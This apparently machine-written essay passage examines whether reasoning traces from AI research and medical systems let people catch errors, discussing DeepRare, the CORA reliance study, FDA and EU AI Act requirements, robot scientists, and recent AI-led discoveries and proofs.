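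Research on stated beliefs partly supports both views. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave with the decisions they made. The decisions did not always fit the stated probabilities and the instructions, but they fit considerably better in more capable models. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, 94% of the hypotheses that models wrote down as worth exploring named at least one option that the model then tried. This result is easy to achieve because a hypothesis could name several options. It also doesn't show that the hypothesis led to the choice, because both could have come from a preference that the model never wrote down.

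Editing the record would be a better test, just as editing a chain of thought is a better test than reading it. A researcher could stop a run and, in a copy of the registry, reverse the evidence for one hypothesis and lower its probability from 0.9 to 0.1. A new session would then continue from the edited copy without the old conversation, which might remind the agent of its earlier view. If the agent still chose the same experiments and reached the same conclusion, the registry would have had little influence on it. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not run such a test.

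If an agent failed this test, the probabilities and reasons in its registry would be unreliable, but an auditor could still rerun the calculations attached as evidence. Being able to rerun them is a reason to keep the record even if, as Filbry and colleagues suggest, the best models no longer need a strict harness to reason well.

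## Can doctors use a reasoning trace to catch errors?

Queen and colleagues' reviewers missed most of the planted errors, even with an audit agent and an hour. A doctor often has a few minutes per patient. Several medical systems now present a diagnosis with the evidence behind it, and researchers have tested whether doctors who see such evidence notice when the advice is wrong. The answer also matters legally, because US and EU rules rely partly on doctors to check the software's advice.

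### How DeepRare reaches a diagnosis

DeepRare diagnoses rare diseases, which doctors often take more than five years to identify. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, which *Nature* published in February 2026. Its central host is a language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, which stores the information it collects about the patient in a memory bank and directs more than 40 tools in six groups.

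The process starts with a doctor's description of the patient. One tool translates the symptoms into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities. Other tools search the web and the medical literature, look for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 past cases, and run older diagnostic programs. If the doctor supplies gene sequencing results, a program called Exomiser ranks the patient's gene variants by likely importance. The host then proposes a list of diseases.

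Next, DeepRare searches for information about each proposed disease, and the host judges whether it still fits the patient. If the host rules out every candidate, the process starts again with a wider search. Otherwise, the host ranks the remaining diseases and writes a rationale for each, with links to sources. Software removes any links that don't work.

DeepRare relies on a language model's judgement at this stage, whereas DENDRAL tested its candidates against a measured spectrum. The host also writes the rationale after choosing the list of diseases, so a doctor can trust the record of what DeepRare searched for more than its explanation of why one disease ranked above another.

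Zhao and colleagues mainly measured how often DeepRare ranked the right disease first:

| Information given | Test cases | DeepRare | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Average over public test sets | 57.18% | 33.39% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning) |
| Symptoms | 163 patients, Xinhua Hospital, Shanghai | 64.4% | 54.6% (average of five experienced doctors) |
| Symptoms and genes | 168 patients, Xinhua Hospital | 69.1% | 55.9% (Exomiser) |
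| Symptoms and genes | 162 patients, Hunan Children's Hospital | 63.6% | 58.0% (Exomiser) |

The average combines scores ranging from 78% on one set of published cases to 29% on discharge notes from a Boston hospital. The five doctors could look things up, but they worked from the list of standard terms and never saw the patient or the original notes, so the result does not show that DeepRare would beat them in a clinic. Exomiser is one of DeepRare's tools, so the last two rows show how much the rest of the system adds to it.

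DeepRare's harness more than doubled how often GPT-4o ranked the right disease first, from 26% to 55% of cases on five public test sets. The choice of host model mattered little. Unlike the two similar harnesses that Ríos-García and colleagues compared, DeepRare's harness gives the model past cases and literature that it would otherwise lack.

### What the 95.4% agreement measured

Ten specialists in rare diseases checked the references DeepRare gave for its diagnoses in 180 cases, with three specialists reviewing each case. They saw the patient's information, the diagnosis and the list of references, and marked each reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the diagnosis. On average, they accepted 95.4% of the references in a case. The paper's abstract reports this result as experts agreeing with 95.4% of DeepRare's reasoning chains, but the specialists did not rate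 whether the references justified the diagnosis or whether DeepRare had weighed the patient's symptoms sensibly.

A reference can be relevant to a wrong diagnosis. DeepRare's first choice is wrong in about four in ten cases on the public test sets. If the 180 cases were typical, the specialists must have accepted most of the references given for wrong diagnoses too. The high score is therefore good evidence that DeepRare seldom invents sources, but a doctor can't use the quality of the references to tell a right diagnosis from a wrong one.

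Zhao and colleagues' own study of failures supports this reading. Three specialists classified 200 cases in which the right disease was not among DeepRare's top five:

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| It gave too much weight to some findings and too little to others | 41.0% |
| It chose a disease that closely resembles the right one | 38.5% |
| It chose a different disease with a related cause | 15.5% |
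| It got a fact wrong in its reasoning | 2.5% |
| It misused the evidence it had retrieved | 2.5% |

In one example of the most common kind of failure, DeepRare gave too much weight to a positive antibody test, which occurs in many diseases, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which points to very few. This error could occur even if every reference were genuine. To catch it, a doctor would have to know how much each finding should count, and the rationale would help only if it showed how much weight DeepRare gave each one. A graph with a separate strength for each argument, like those in ArgEval, would at least give the doctor a number to dispute.

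### A system trained to search

DeepRare's designers wrote its procedure by hand. In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on DeepRare, trained a model to choose its own steps. Their system, Deep-DxSearch, can take five actions: reason, look up a disease in guidelines, match the patient with past cases, search the literature, or give a diagnosis. It can draw on profiles of more than 16,000 diseases, more than 150,000 patient records and about 27 million biomedical documents.

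In training, the model attempted many cases and was rewarded both for finding useful evidence and for diagnosing correctly. Rewarding both improved accuracy by 13.7% over rewarding the diagnosis alone. The trained system ranked the right disease first in 42.2% of common-disease cases and 52.5% of rare-disease cases, compared with 23.0% and 34.0% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o, given the same documents but not this training, reached 24.0% on common diseases.

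These test cases came from the same collections as the training cases. On cases from two other sources, Deep-DxSearch's lead over ordinary search-assisted models shrank from 29.7% to 9.7%. Its scores cannot be compared with DeepRare's because the two papers mostly used different cases.

The trace in Deep-DxSearch is the sequence of actions the model took, and each result could affect its next choice, so the trace is a better record of the investigation than a summary written at the end. But the model interprets the search results internally, so the trace, like DeepRare's, has a gap between the evidence and the diagnosis.

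With Deep-DxSearch's help, doctors' average accuracy on 150 real cases rose from 45.6% to 69.1%. The doctors also preferred its cited evidence to DeepSeek-R1's unsourced reasoning. But a doctor who copied the system's diagnosis without reading the evidence might have improved too. To find out whether a trace helps doctors catch errors, researchers have to look at the cases where the system was wrong.

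### Sources that make wrong advice convincing

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

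The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's advice and abandoned 23 right ones. What they did when they disagreed with CORA depended heavily on whether they thought a passage supported its answer:

| Situation | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
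| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors had good reason to give weight to supporting passages. CORA's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question found support for it, compared with 65.8% when they found none. Checking the sources therefore caught many wrong answers. But when a wrong answer passed this check, the doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that some passages named the right disease or drug but lacked the fact needed to settle the question.

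The lower row of the table contains only 48 decisions, so the percentages are rough. Nobody assigned the passages at random, and a doctor who was already unsure may have been readier both to see support in a passage and to change their answer. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, so it can't show whether the sources did more good than harm. The obvious next experiment would include that group and another that saw wrong answers with passages that were merely on the right topic.

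In some ways the test made checking easier than it would be in a clinic. Software had highlighted the relevant sentences, and the doctors had to judge every passage, whereas a busy doctor might not open the sources at all. The researchers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

Chanda and colleagues write that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. The second paper on drug D would be an exception, because it would still plainly support recommending the drug after the trial was retracted. Even a careful doctor would miss the error unless the trace showed the retraction.

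### Do reasons work better than sources?

In an earlier experiment, from 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Some saw only an AI model's advice, while others also saw a heat map of the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. When the researchers deliberately biased the advice to make it wrong, the clinicians' accuracy fell from 73.0% to 61.7% without the heat map and to 63.9% with it. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. The heat maps sometimes highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have made the clinicians doubt the advice.

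Written reasons may do no better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% of the time with one, again a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations raised the share of decisions in which participants relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but not because participants caught more errors. Chanda and colleagues cite similar findings, including a study in which people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones.

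Giving doctors reasons to doubt the machine's answer looks more promising. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested an assistant that gave reasons against its own answer when users seemed to trust it too much, and reasons in favour when they seemed to trust it too little. Among users with high trust, over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Among those with low trust, the share who wrongly ignored the assistant fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. The users were answering science questions rather than treating patients, so the approach still needs to be tested in medicine. But the result suggests that a trace for doctors should include the best evidence against the diagnosis, which a system like DeepRare could take from its checking stage.

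No form of explanation will help much if the doctor doesn't know the right answer either. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without AI advice, the clinicians chose the best treatment in only 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%). The experiment compared AI advice that recommended one treatment, listed a few to consider, or listed a few to avoid. The two lists leave more of the reasoning to the doctor, which could limit over-reliance but also demands more of a doctor who is already struggling.

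Checking also takes time. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews two randomised trials by Ethan Goh and colleagues in which doctors could question GPT-4 freely. In the first, on diagnosis, access to GPT-4 did not significantly change the doctors' scores, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, on managing patients, the doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case. The trials did not separate the effect of GPT-4's reasons from that of its answers, so it is unclear whether the doctors spent the extra time checking.

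### Does medicine need explanations at all?

Some researchers think the effort would be better spent on proving that a system works. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should judge a diagnostic program as they judge a drug, by testing it carefully for a specific use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding it. A good trial can be a better guide than a convincing explanation, since plausible theories about how a disease works have led doctors to give patients useless or harmful treatments.

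Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by examining the explanations. A heat map may show which part of a lung image influenced a program's output, but not whether the influence came from a sign of pneumonia or something irrelevant. Doctors usually assume that the program relied on what they would have noticed there. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations help developers find faults in a model, but they doubt that current methods can justify a decision about a particular patient, and recommend thorough testing instead. The planted-hint experiments on language models have since strengthened their case.

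The other side points out that a mistake can improve a model's test score. In the 1990s researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. They were, but only because hospitals gave them intensive care. If a hospital had sent them home on the model's advice, some of them could have died. According to Rich Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, the researchers found the problem because that model consisted of readable rules. A more accurate neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and testing it on more records of the same kind would have confirmed it.

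London could reply that the records were the wrong test, and that a trial where the model's advice decided who was sent home would have revealed the danger to asthma patients. It would have, but only after some of those patients had been harmed. Reading the rules was a cheaper and safer way to find the fault. However, the developers did that reading, and Ghassemi and colleagues do not object to developers inspecting a model this way.

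The dispute is harder to settle at the bedside, where a doctor may have information that the program lacks, such as that a patient stopped taking a drug last week. As with MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the doctor then needs the reason behind the advice to judge whether to override it. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients, too, should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. They wanted to know what data the program had used, how biased it might be, how well it performed, and how the work was divided between the program and the doctor, but did not ask for a full account of the program's workings.

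Defenders of accuracy can answer that doctors who contest good advice will often make it worse. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors using CORA did no better than CORA alone, and *AI Consilium* reports that a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also found no clear advantage for doctors working with an AI over the AI alone. But these studies used written cases that gave the program all the relevant facts, so they leave out cases where the program has missed something about the patient, which is when a doctor has most to add. A study of real consultations could compare how often doctors' objections to AI advice were right when the program had missed such a fact and when it hadn't.

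Explanations have not reliably helped doctors catch a system's errors, so the evidence so far favours testing as the main reason to trust one. Doctors may still need a trace. A list of the patient facts that the program used, and of those it lacked, is easy to check and does not depend on whether the model describes its own reasoning faithfully. A persuasive paragraph arguing for the diagnosis is harder to check and may do more harm.

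### What US law asks

In the US, a trace can help determine whether a program counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must work from ordinary medical information, and support a health professional's decision rather than replace it. It must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

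The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The guidance is not binding. To meet the review condition, the FDA recommends telling the professional, in plain language:

- what the software is for, and which patients it suits
- what information it needs, and which items are missing for this patient
- how the method works, and what data it relies on
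- how well it performed in clinical studies, including for groups it may not suit
- how its logic applied to this patient

This list combines the two sides of the dispute, because a doctor should see both the reasons and the test results. It also requires more than the rationale and links that DeepRare provides. The FDA adds that too much information can defeat the purpose, so the most important items should come first.

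Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check. The FDA also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, which it says gets worse under time pressure. In one example from the guidance, a program recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against such a program if only one choice is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. A modern MYCIN might qualify for routine infections but probably not for suspected meningitis, where treatment can't wait.

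DeepRare's gene mode would probably count as a device however good its trace was, because it reads files of gene variants, which the FDA classes as patterns. The version that uses only symptoms avoids that problem, but it also draws on general web searches and Wikipedia, and the FDA expects medical information to come from well-understood and accepted sources.

The exemption depends on what the software is intended to let a professional do. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but it does not require every developer to show that doctors catch errors. A system like CORA could therefore present its sources clearly and still lead doctors to give up correct answers. Testing users with some deliberately wrong recommendations would check more directly whether they catch errors.

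### What EU law asks, and when

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it calls high-risk. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients meets this condition.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It doesn't specifically require a record of the system's reasoning, so a log could comply without explaining any diagnosis. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output and use it properly. The system's instructions must also describe its accuracy and limitations.

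Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system can understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults, and override its output. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise this last duty in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, arguing that the Act puts the responsibility mainly on the system's provider and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The medical experiments give this criticism some support. Chanda and colleagues cite a study in which flawed advice from a language model reduced doctors' accuracy even though they had been trained to use AI.

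None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Date the duties apply |
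|---|---|
| Systems in the uses listed in the Act's Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A device model lawfully on the market before its compliance date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The Commission may also limit particular duties where device law already gives equal protection. In December 2025 it proposed a larger change, moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The July regulation made that move for machinery but not for medical devices.

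## Have these systems found anything new, and what stands in the way?

DeepRare and similar programs look for diseases that doctors have already described. A research system is supposed to find something nobody knew, so nobody can check its results against known answers. Several systems have produced new results that later experiments supported, at least in part. Outsiders can trace some of these results back to single measurements, but they can retrace very little of the work behind the others.

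### Adam and the yeast genes

A robot scientist combines AI software with laboratory machines to form hypotheses, test them and use the results to decide what to do next. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), Ross King and colleagues describe one called Adam, which investigated which genes in baker's yeast made the enzymes responsible for certain chemical reactions. Biologists knew that the reactions took place but had not identified the genes.

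Each of Adam's hypotheses linked one gene to one class of enzyme. *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Gower, Korovin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example YER152C → 2.6.1.39, where the first part names a gene and the second is the standard code for a type of reaction. Adam already had a logical model of what each class of enzyme does, so it only had to find which gene belonged to which class. It chose candidates by searching for yeast genes that resembled known enzyme genes in other organisms.

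Adam then worked out what each hypothesis predicted. If a gene makes a certain enzyme, yeast without that gene should grow differently when particular chemicals are added to its food. Adam's robots grew the strains and measured their growth. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and King's team reported that the results supported 12 that had no earlier evidence. The team confirmed some of these conclusions by hand.

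The record links 6.6 million growth measurements to their experiments and hypotheses, so an auditor can trace a conclusion back to the measurements behind it. But the discoveries were small, because Adam was filling some gaps in a model of yeast's chemistry that people had already built.

### The Chalmers yeast study

King later worked with a team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that added language models to this approach. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, began with about 60,000 structured relationships from public databases, such as which chemicals harm a strain that lacks a given gene. They used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules covering many examples, and found 735 patterns, which they call logic programs. One pattern picks out the strains that tolerate lithium poorly.

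The team then connected the patterns to amino acids. An earlier dataset gave the amino acid levels in 4,678 strains, each missing one gene, and 390 of the patterns matched distinct groups of those strains. The team used regression to estimate whether each pattern went with high or low levels of each amino acid. For example, strains sensitive to lithium tended to contain less arginine, so adding arginine might help yeast survive lithium. The team counted every nonzero coefficient as a hypothesis, which gave 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. This count is generous because it includes almost a third of the 6,240 possible pairings.

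GPT-4o, an older language model, explained each selected hypothesis and drafted several plans for testing it. In a second call, the model picked the best plan, and in a third it turned that plan into instructions for the robots. Software checked the instructions and, if they failed, had them rewritten up to three times. Each experiment included a control, an amino acid that the regression had not linked to the trait. The robots grew the yeast for 20 hours, measured its growth and analysed the chemicals inside the cells.

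| Added to the yeast | Source of stress | Predicted resistance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher, but the control raised it far more |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower, and the control lowered it as much |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | Little effect |
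| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | Little effect |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No decrease, according to data already on file |

Resistance changed as predicted in three of the nine cases, most clearly for arginine and caffeine. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53.4%, and each millimole per litre of arginine cut it by a further 19.0% beyond the separate effects of the two substances. At 5 millimoles per litre, this extra reduction compounds to about 65%, compared with 31.6% for the control amino acid. Arginine is therefore not the only amino acid that makes caffeine more harmful.

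Each hypothesis also assumed that the added substance would build up inside the cells. Of the three successes, this happened only with arginine. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, as predicted, but did not accumulate. Brunnsåker and colleagues suspect that the cells converted it into another substance that caused the effect.

The aminoadipate result came from a second round, after the glutamate and formic acid experiment went against the software's prediction. The software then looked for other substances whose levels inside the cells were associated with better growth, and chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one that the laboratory had in stock. Aminoadipate and formic acid are both highly toxic to yeast, and the reported "rescue" means that together they did less harm than their separate effects would suggest. The team acknowledges that this could happen simply because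 badly poisoned cells have little growth left to lose.

The last row of the table shows a benefit of keeping good records. Proline had been the control in the aminoadipate experiment, so when the system later generated a hypothesis about proline and formic acid, a database search found relevant results. Those results counted against the hypothesis, so the team could give it a low priority without growing more yeast.

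People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, moved some plates between machines, carried files between computers that were not on a network, and reviewed every plan for safety. The researchers also made a large contribution by defining the system's scope and limits, which included choosing the databases, the forms a hypothesis could take and the experiments the robots could run. They say that no other intellectual input was necessary after that.

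An outsider can trace each hypothesis to its logic program, its regression coefficient and its growth curves, and can read every prompt and reply. This is useful because the published article's summary table contradicts its text. The table gives the glutamate and formic acid result in the opposite direction, and lists glutamine as building up in the cells when, according to the text, it did not. The data are public, so a reader can check which version is right.

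### Robin, Co-Scientist and Kosmos

Newer systems give language models more freedom to choose the question and the form of the hypothesis. Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses several agents to read papers, suggest experiments and analyse the results. Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) used it to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear debris, and listed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells in the laboratory. Robin analysed the results and suggested a second set of drugs, including ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil helped the cells clear more debris.

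This confirmed an effect on cultured cells but did not show that the drug protects anyone's sight. FutureHouse released Robin's code and examples of its output, so outsiders can see which papers and results preceded each suggestion. It is harder to see why ripasudil made the list, because a language model ranked the candidates by comparing them in pairs.

Google's Co-Scientist also ranks ideas by comparing them in a tournament of debates between agents. Gottweis and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, report that the system suggested drugs that slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. It also proposed that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses. A team at Imperial College London had reached the same answer through years of experiments but had not yet published it.

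That match is good evidence that the hypothesis was correct, but weaker evidence that it was new. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the researchers had given Co-Scientist one of their earlier papers, which contained an important part of the answer. Outsiders could read the prompt and the system's proposal, but at first only selected testers could use the system. A tournament score also shows only how often a model ranked one idea above another, not why.

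Kosmos, from FutureHouse's spin-off Edison Scientific, comes closer to an auditable record. It works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, and every statement in its final report cites either a paper or the code that produced the result. Mitchener and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check 102 statements from its reports:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
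| Based on data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Based on the literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines findings | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

The last type is the smallest group, so its rate is uncertain, but it is also the most likely to contain a new idea. Citations help less with this type, because a reader who opens both sources must still judge whether they justify the conclusion.

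Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries made by Kosmos. Three reproduced findings from unpublished or recently posted manuscripts that Kosmos did not access while running, and they consider the other four new. One of these is that higher levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart. That conclusion came from statistical analysis of existing data, so it still needs experimental confirmation.

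### Anthropic's repeating DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that its scientists gave only high-level direction. The agents searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The Straits Times' *Anthropic touts AI-led biology discovery* reports that about 950 agents spent 21 hours on the task and narrowed more than 200,000 genes to 20 worth a closer look.

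One agent noticed a series of DNA repeats beside the gene for one of these enzymes. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues named the family ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. The repeats, each about 200 letters long, resemble the ones that led scientists to CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that they later turned into a gene-editing tool. Laboratory experiments confirmed that the viruses copy the repeats into separate pieces of RNA during infection.

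Nobody yet knows what ART does. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes the geneticist Aaron Engelhart, who calls the results interesting but says they "don't demonstrate gene editing". Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 study had already described the enzyme and the stretch of DNA beside it in one virus. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats, connect them with a neighbouring gene and propose that the three parts belong together.

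The agents' transcripts are good evidence of how this happened. Yoon and colleagues say the transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats, and that signals inside the model respond to repeated DNA. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not describe the exact prompts, so outsiders know less about what the agents were told.

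There is also a dispute over who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research describes "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively for that research, which raised the question of whether his work had reached Anthropic's agents. Anthropic denied that it had. A transcript alone cannot settle this, because it records what the agents read during the search but not what the model learned in training. To show that a model reached an idea independently, a developer would also need a searchable record of its training data.

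### What a checked proof settles

Mathematics had a similar dispute in the same month. OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said that OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denied having seen that work (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). A computer had checked the proof, so the dispute over credit did not cast doubt on the theorem.

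OpenAI followed this in October with a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the proof came with a version for Lean. Readers still have to compare the formal statement with the intended one, but they don't have to trust OpenAI or understand the proof to know that it is valid. No such check exists for ripasudil or ART, where more experiments can raise confidence but can't provide proof.

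Mathematicians want more from a proof than validity. The committee for STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now requires a video in which an author explains the work, which implies that a correct proof is not enough to show that its author has learned something.

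Still, a machine's proof can contain a new idea. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction. Mathematicians can study that construction and perhaps use it elsewhere, but someone has to extract it from the proof and explain it.

### When the vocabulary has no words for the answer

A formal system can propose only hypotheses that its language can express. In 1982 Stanley Prusiner argued that scrapie, a disease of sheep, spreads through a protein that has no genes of its own. A medical database that required every infectious agent to be a virus, a bacterium, a fungus or a parasite would have been unable to represent this idea, even if it held all the evidence for it.

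The Chalmers team had a milder form of this problem. The standard vocabulary for yeast traits describes how a mutant differs from normal yeast, but it could not express how one change in a cell relates to another, as in "cells with lower arginine levels resist caffeine better". The team added terms for such changes and for the links between them. They did not formally test how much the extended vocabulary can express.

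Extending the vocabulary works well once someone has noticed the gap, but language models can help earlier. Yoon and colleagues note that ordinary DNA search software sorts genes by features chosen in advance, so it misses anything unusual that those features don't cover. Claude could describe the repeats in ordinary language before anyone had a category for them. A system could let a model propose ideas freely, translate the ones it can into formal statements, and keep the rest on a visible list.

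The translation needs checking because the models in the Chalmers study sometimes confused the direction of an effect when a hypothesis combined several conditions. A narrow vocabulary also has advantages. Gower and colleagues attribute Adam's success partly to a theory that left out many known facts, so that its robots could test every hypothesis the theory produced.

### The explanation nobody thought of

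Even when the vocabulary is adequate, the right hypothesis may never be among those considered. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, but this is reliable only if the true explanation was among the theories they considered. Stanford argues that in the past it often was not.

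One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of inheritance. Darwin proposed that every part of the body sends out tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. He assumed that a parent's features must cause the child's. According to Stanford, he never seriously considered that both might come from the same inherited material, passed down without first being made by the parent's body. An auditor would therefore not have found this better idea even in a perfect record of Darwin's observations and inferences.

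Nobody can list every possible cause of a disease the way DENDRAL could list every candidate molecule. A system can reserve some probability for "none of these", but that gives no clue to what is missing. Using several language models may help less than it seems, because they learn from much of the same literature and may overlook the same causes.

Some of Stanford's critics reply that science now has far more people and more varied methods than it did in Darwin's time, so it should miss fewer alternatives. Stanford answers that modern funding and peer review have made scientists more cautious about unusual theories. AI makes such theories much easier to explore, but a model trained to produce what experts approve of may seldom suggest them.

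The most practical response is to collect more data than the current hypothesis needs. The Chalmers team measured many substances inside the cells, not only the one it had added, so a failed prediction about glutamate could lead to a new hypothesis about aminoadipate. The extra data help only if the system revises its hypothesis when results contradict it, and many agents don't do this.

### Why familiar ideas get better grades

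A new claim usually has less evidence behind it than an old one, so a system that ranks claims by evidence will tend to favour the old one. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren suggested that a bacterium caused most stomach ulcers. Doctors had decades of research on stomach acid, and drugs that reduced acid did heal ulcers for a time. A program that counted studies would have correctly found far more evidence for the acid theory, but its ranking would have been a poor guide to which experiment to run next.

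The search in the Chalmers study has a similar bias. The software looked for patterns starting from the 25 genes with the largest number of recorded traits. These genes provide plenty of data, but the search is more likely to miss patterns that involve only little-studied genes. Unpublished negative results, like those of the antidepressant trials, make the imbalance worse.

The best reply is to keep two scores, one for how well supported a claim is and another for how much a test of it would teach us. Suppose a trial, like the one of drug D, reports a benefit 80% of the time if a claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If the claim has a prior probability of *p*, the information that the trial should provide, on average, is

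*h*(0.2 + 0.6*p*) − *h*(0.2), where *h*(*x*) = −*x* log₂ *x* − (1 − *x*) log₂(1 − *x*)

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount in the result of a fair coin toss. For a well-established claim with a prior of 0.95, the trial would provide about 0.06 bits. For hypothesis H, which has a prior of 0.2, it would provide about 0.18 bits, three times as much, so the less supported claim is the better one to test.

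This doesn't justify testing every neglected idea. A claim with a prior of 0.02 would yield only about 0.02 bits from the same trial. Researchers who want to find the next *Helicobacter*, as the ulcer bacterium is now called, also have to estimate how much would change if an unlikely claim turned out to be true. An auditable system should record that estimate separately from the claim's probability, so that it doesn't raise belief in the claim.

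### Slow tests that settle little

In mathematics and some kinds of programming, a computer can check a candidate solution almost as soon as a model produces it. Zitnik and four co-authors (2026) argue in their review *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative. A system can therefore generate hypotheses much faster than anyone can test them.

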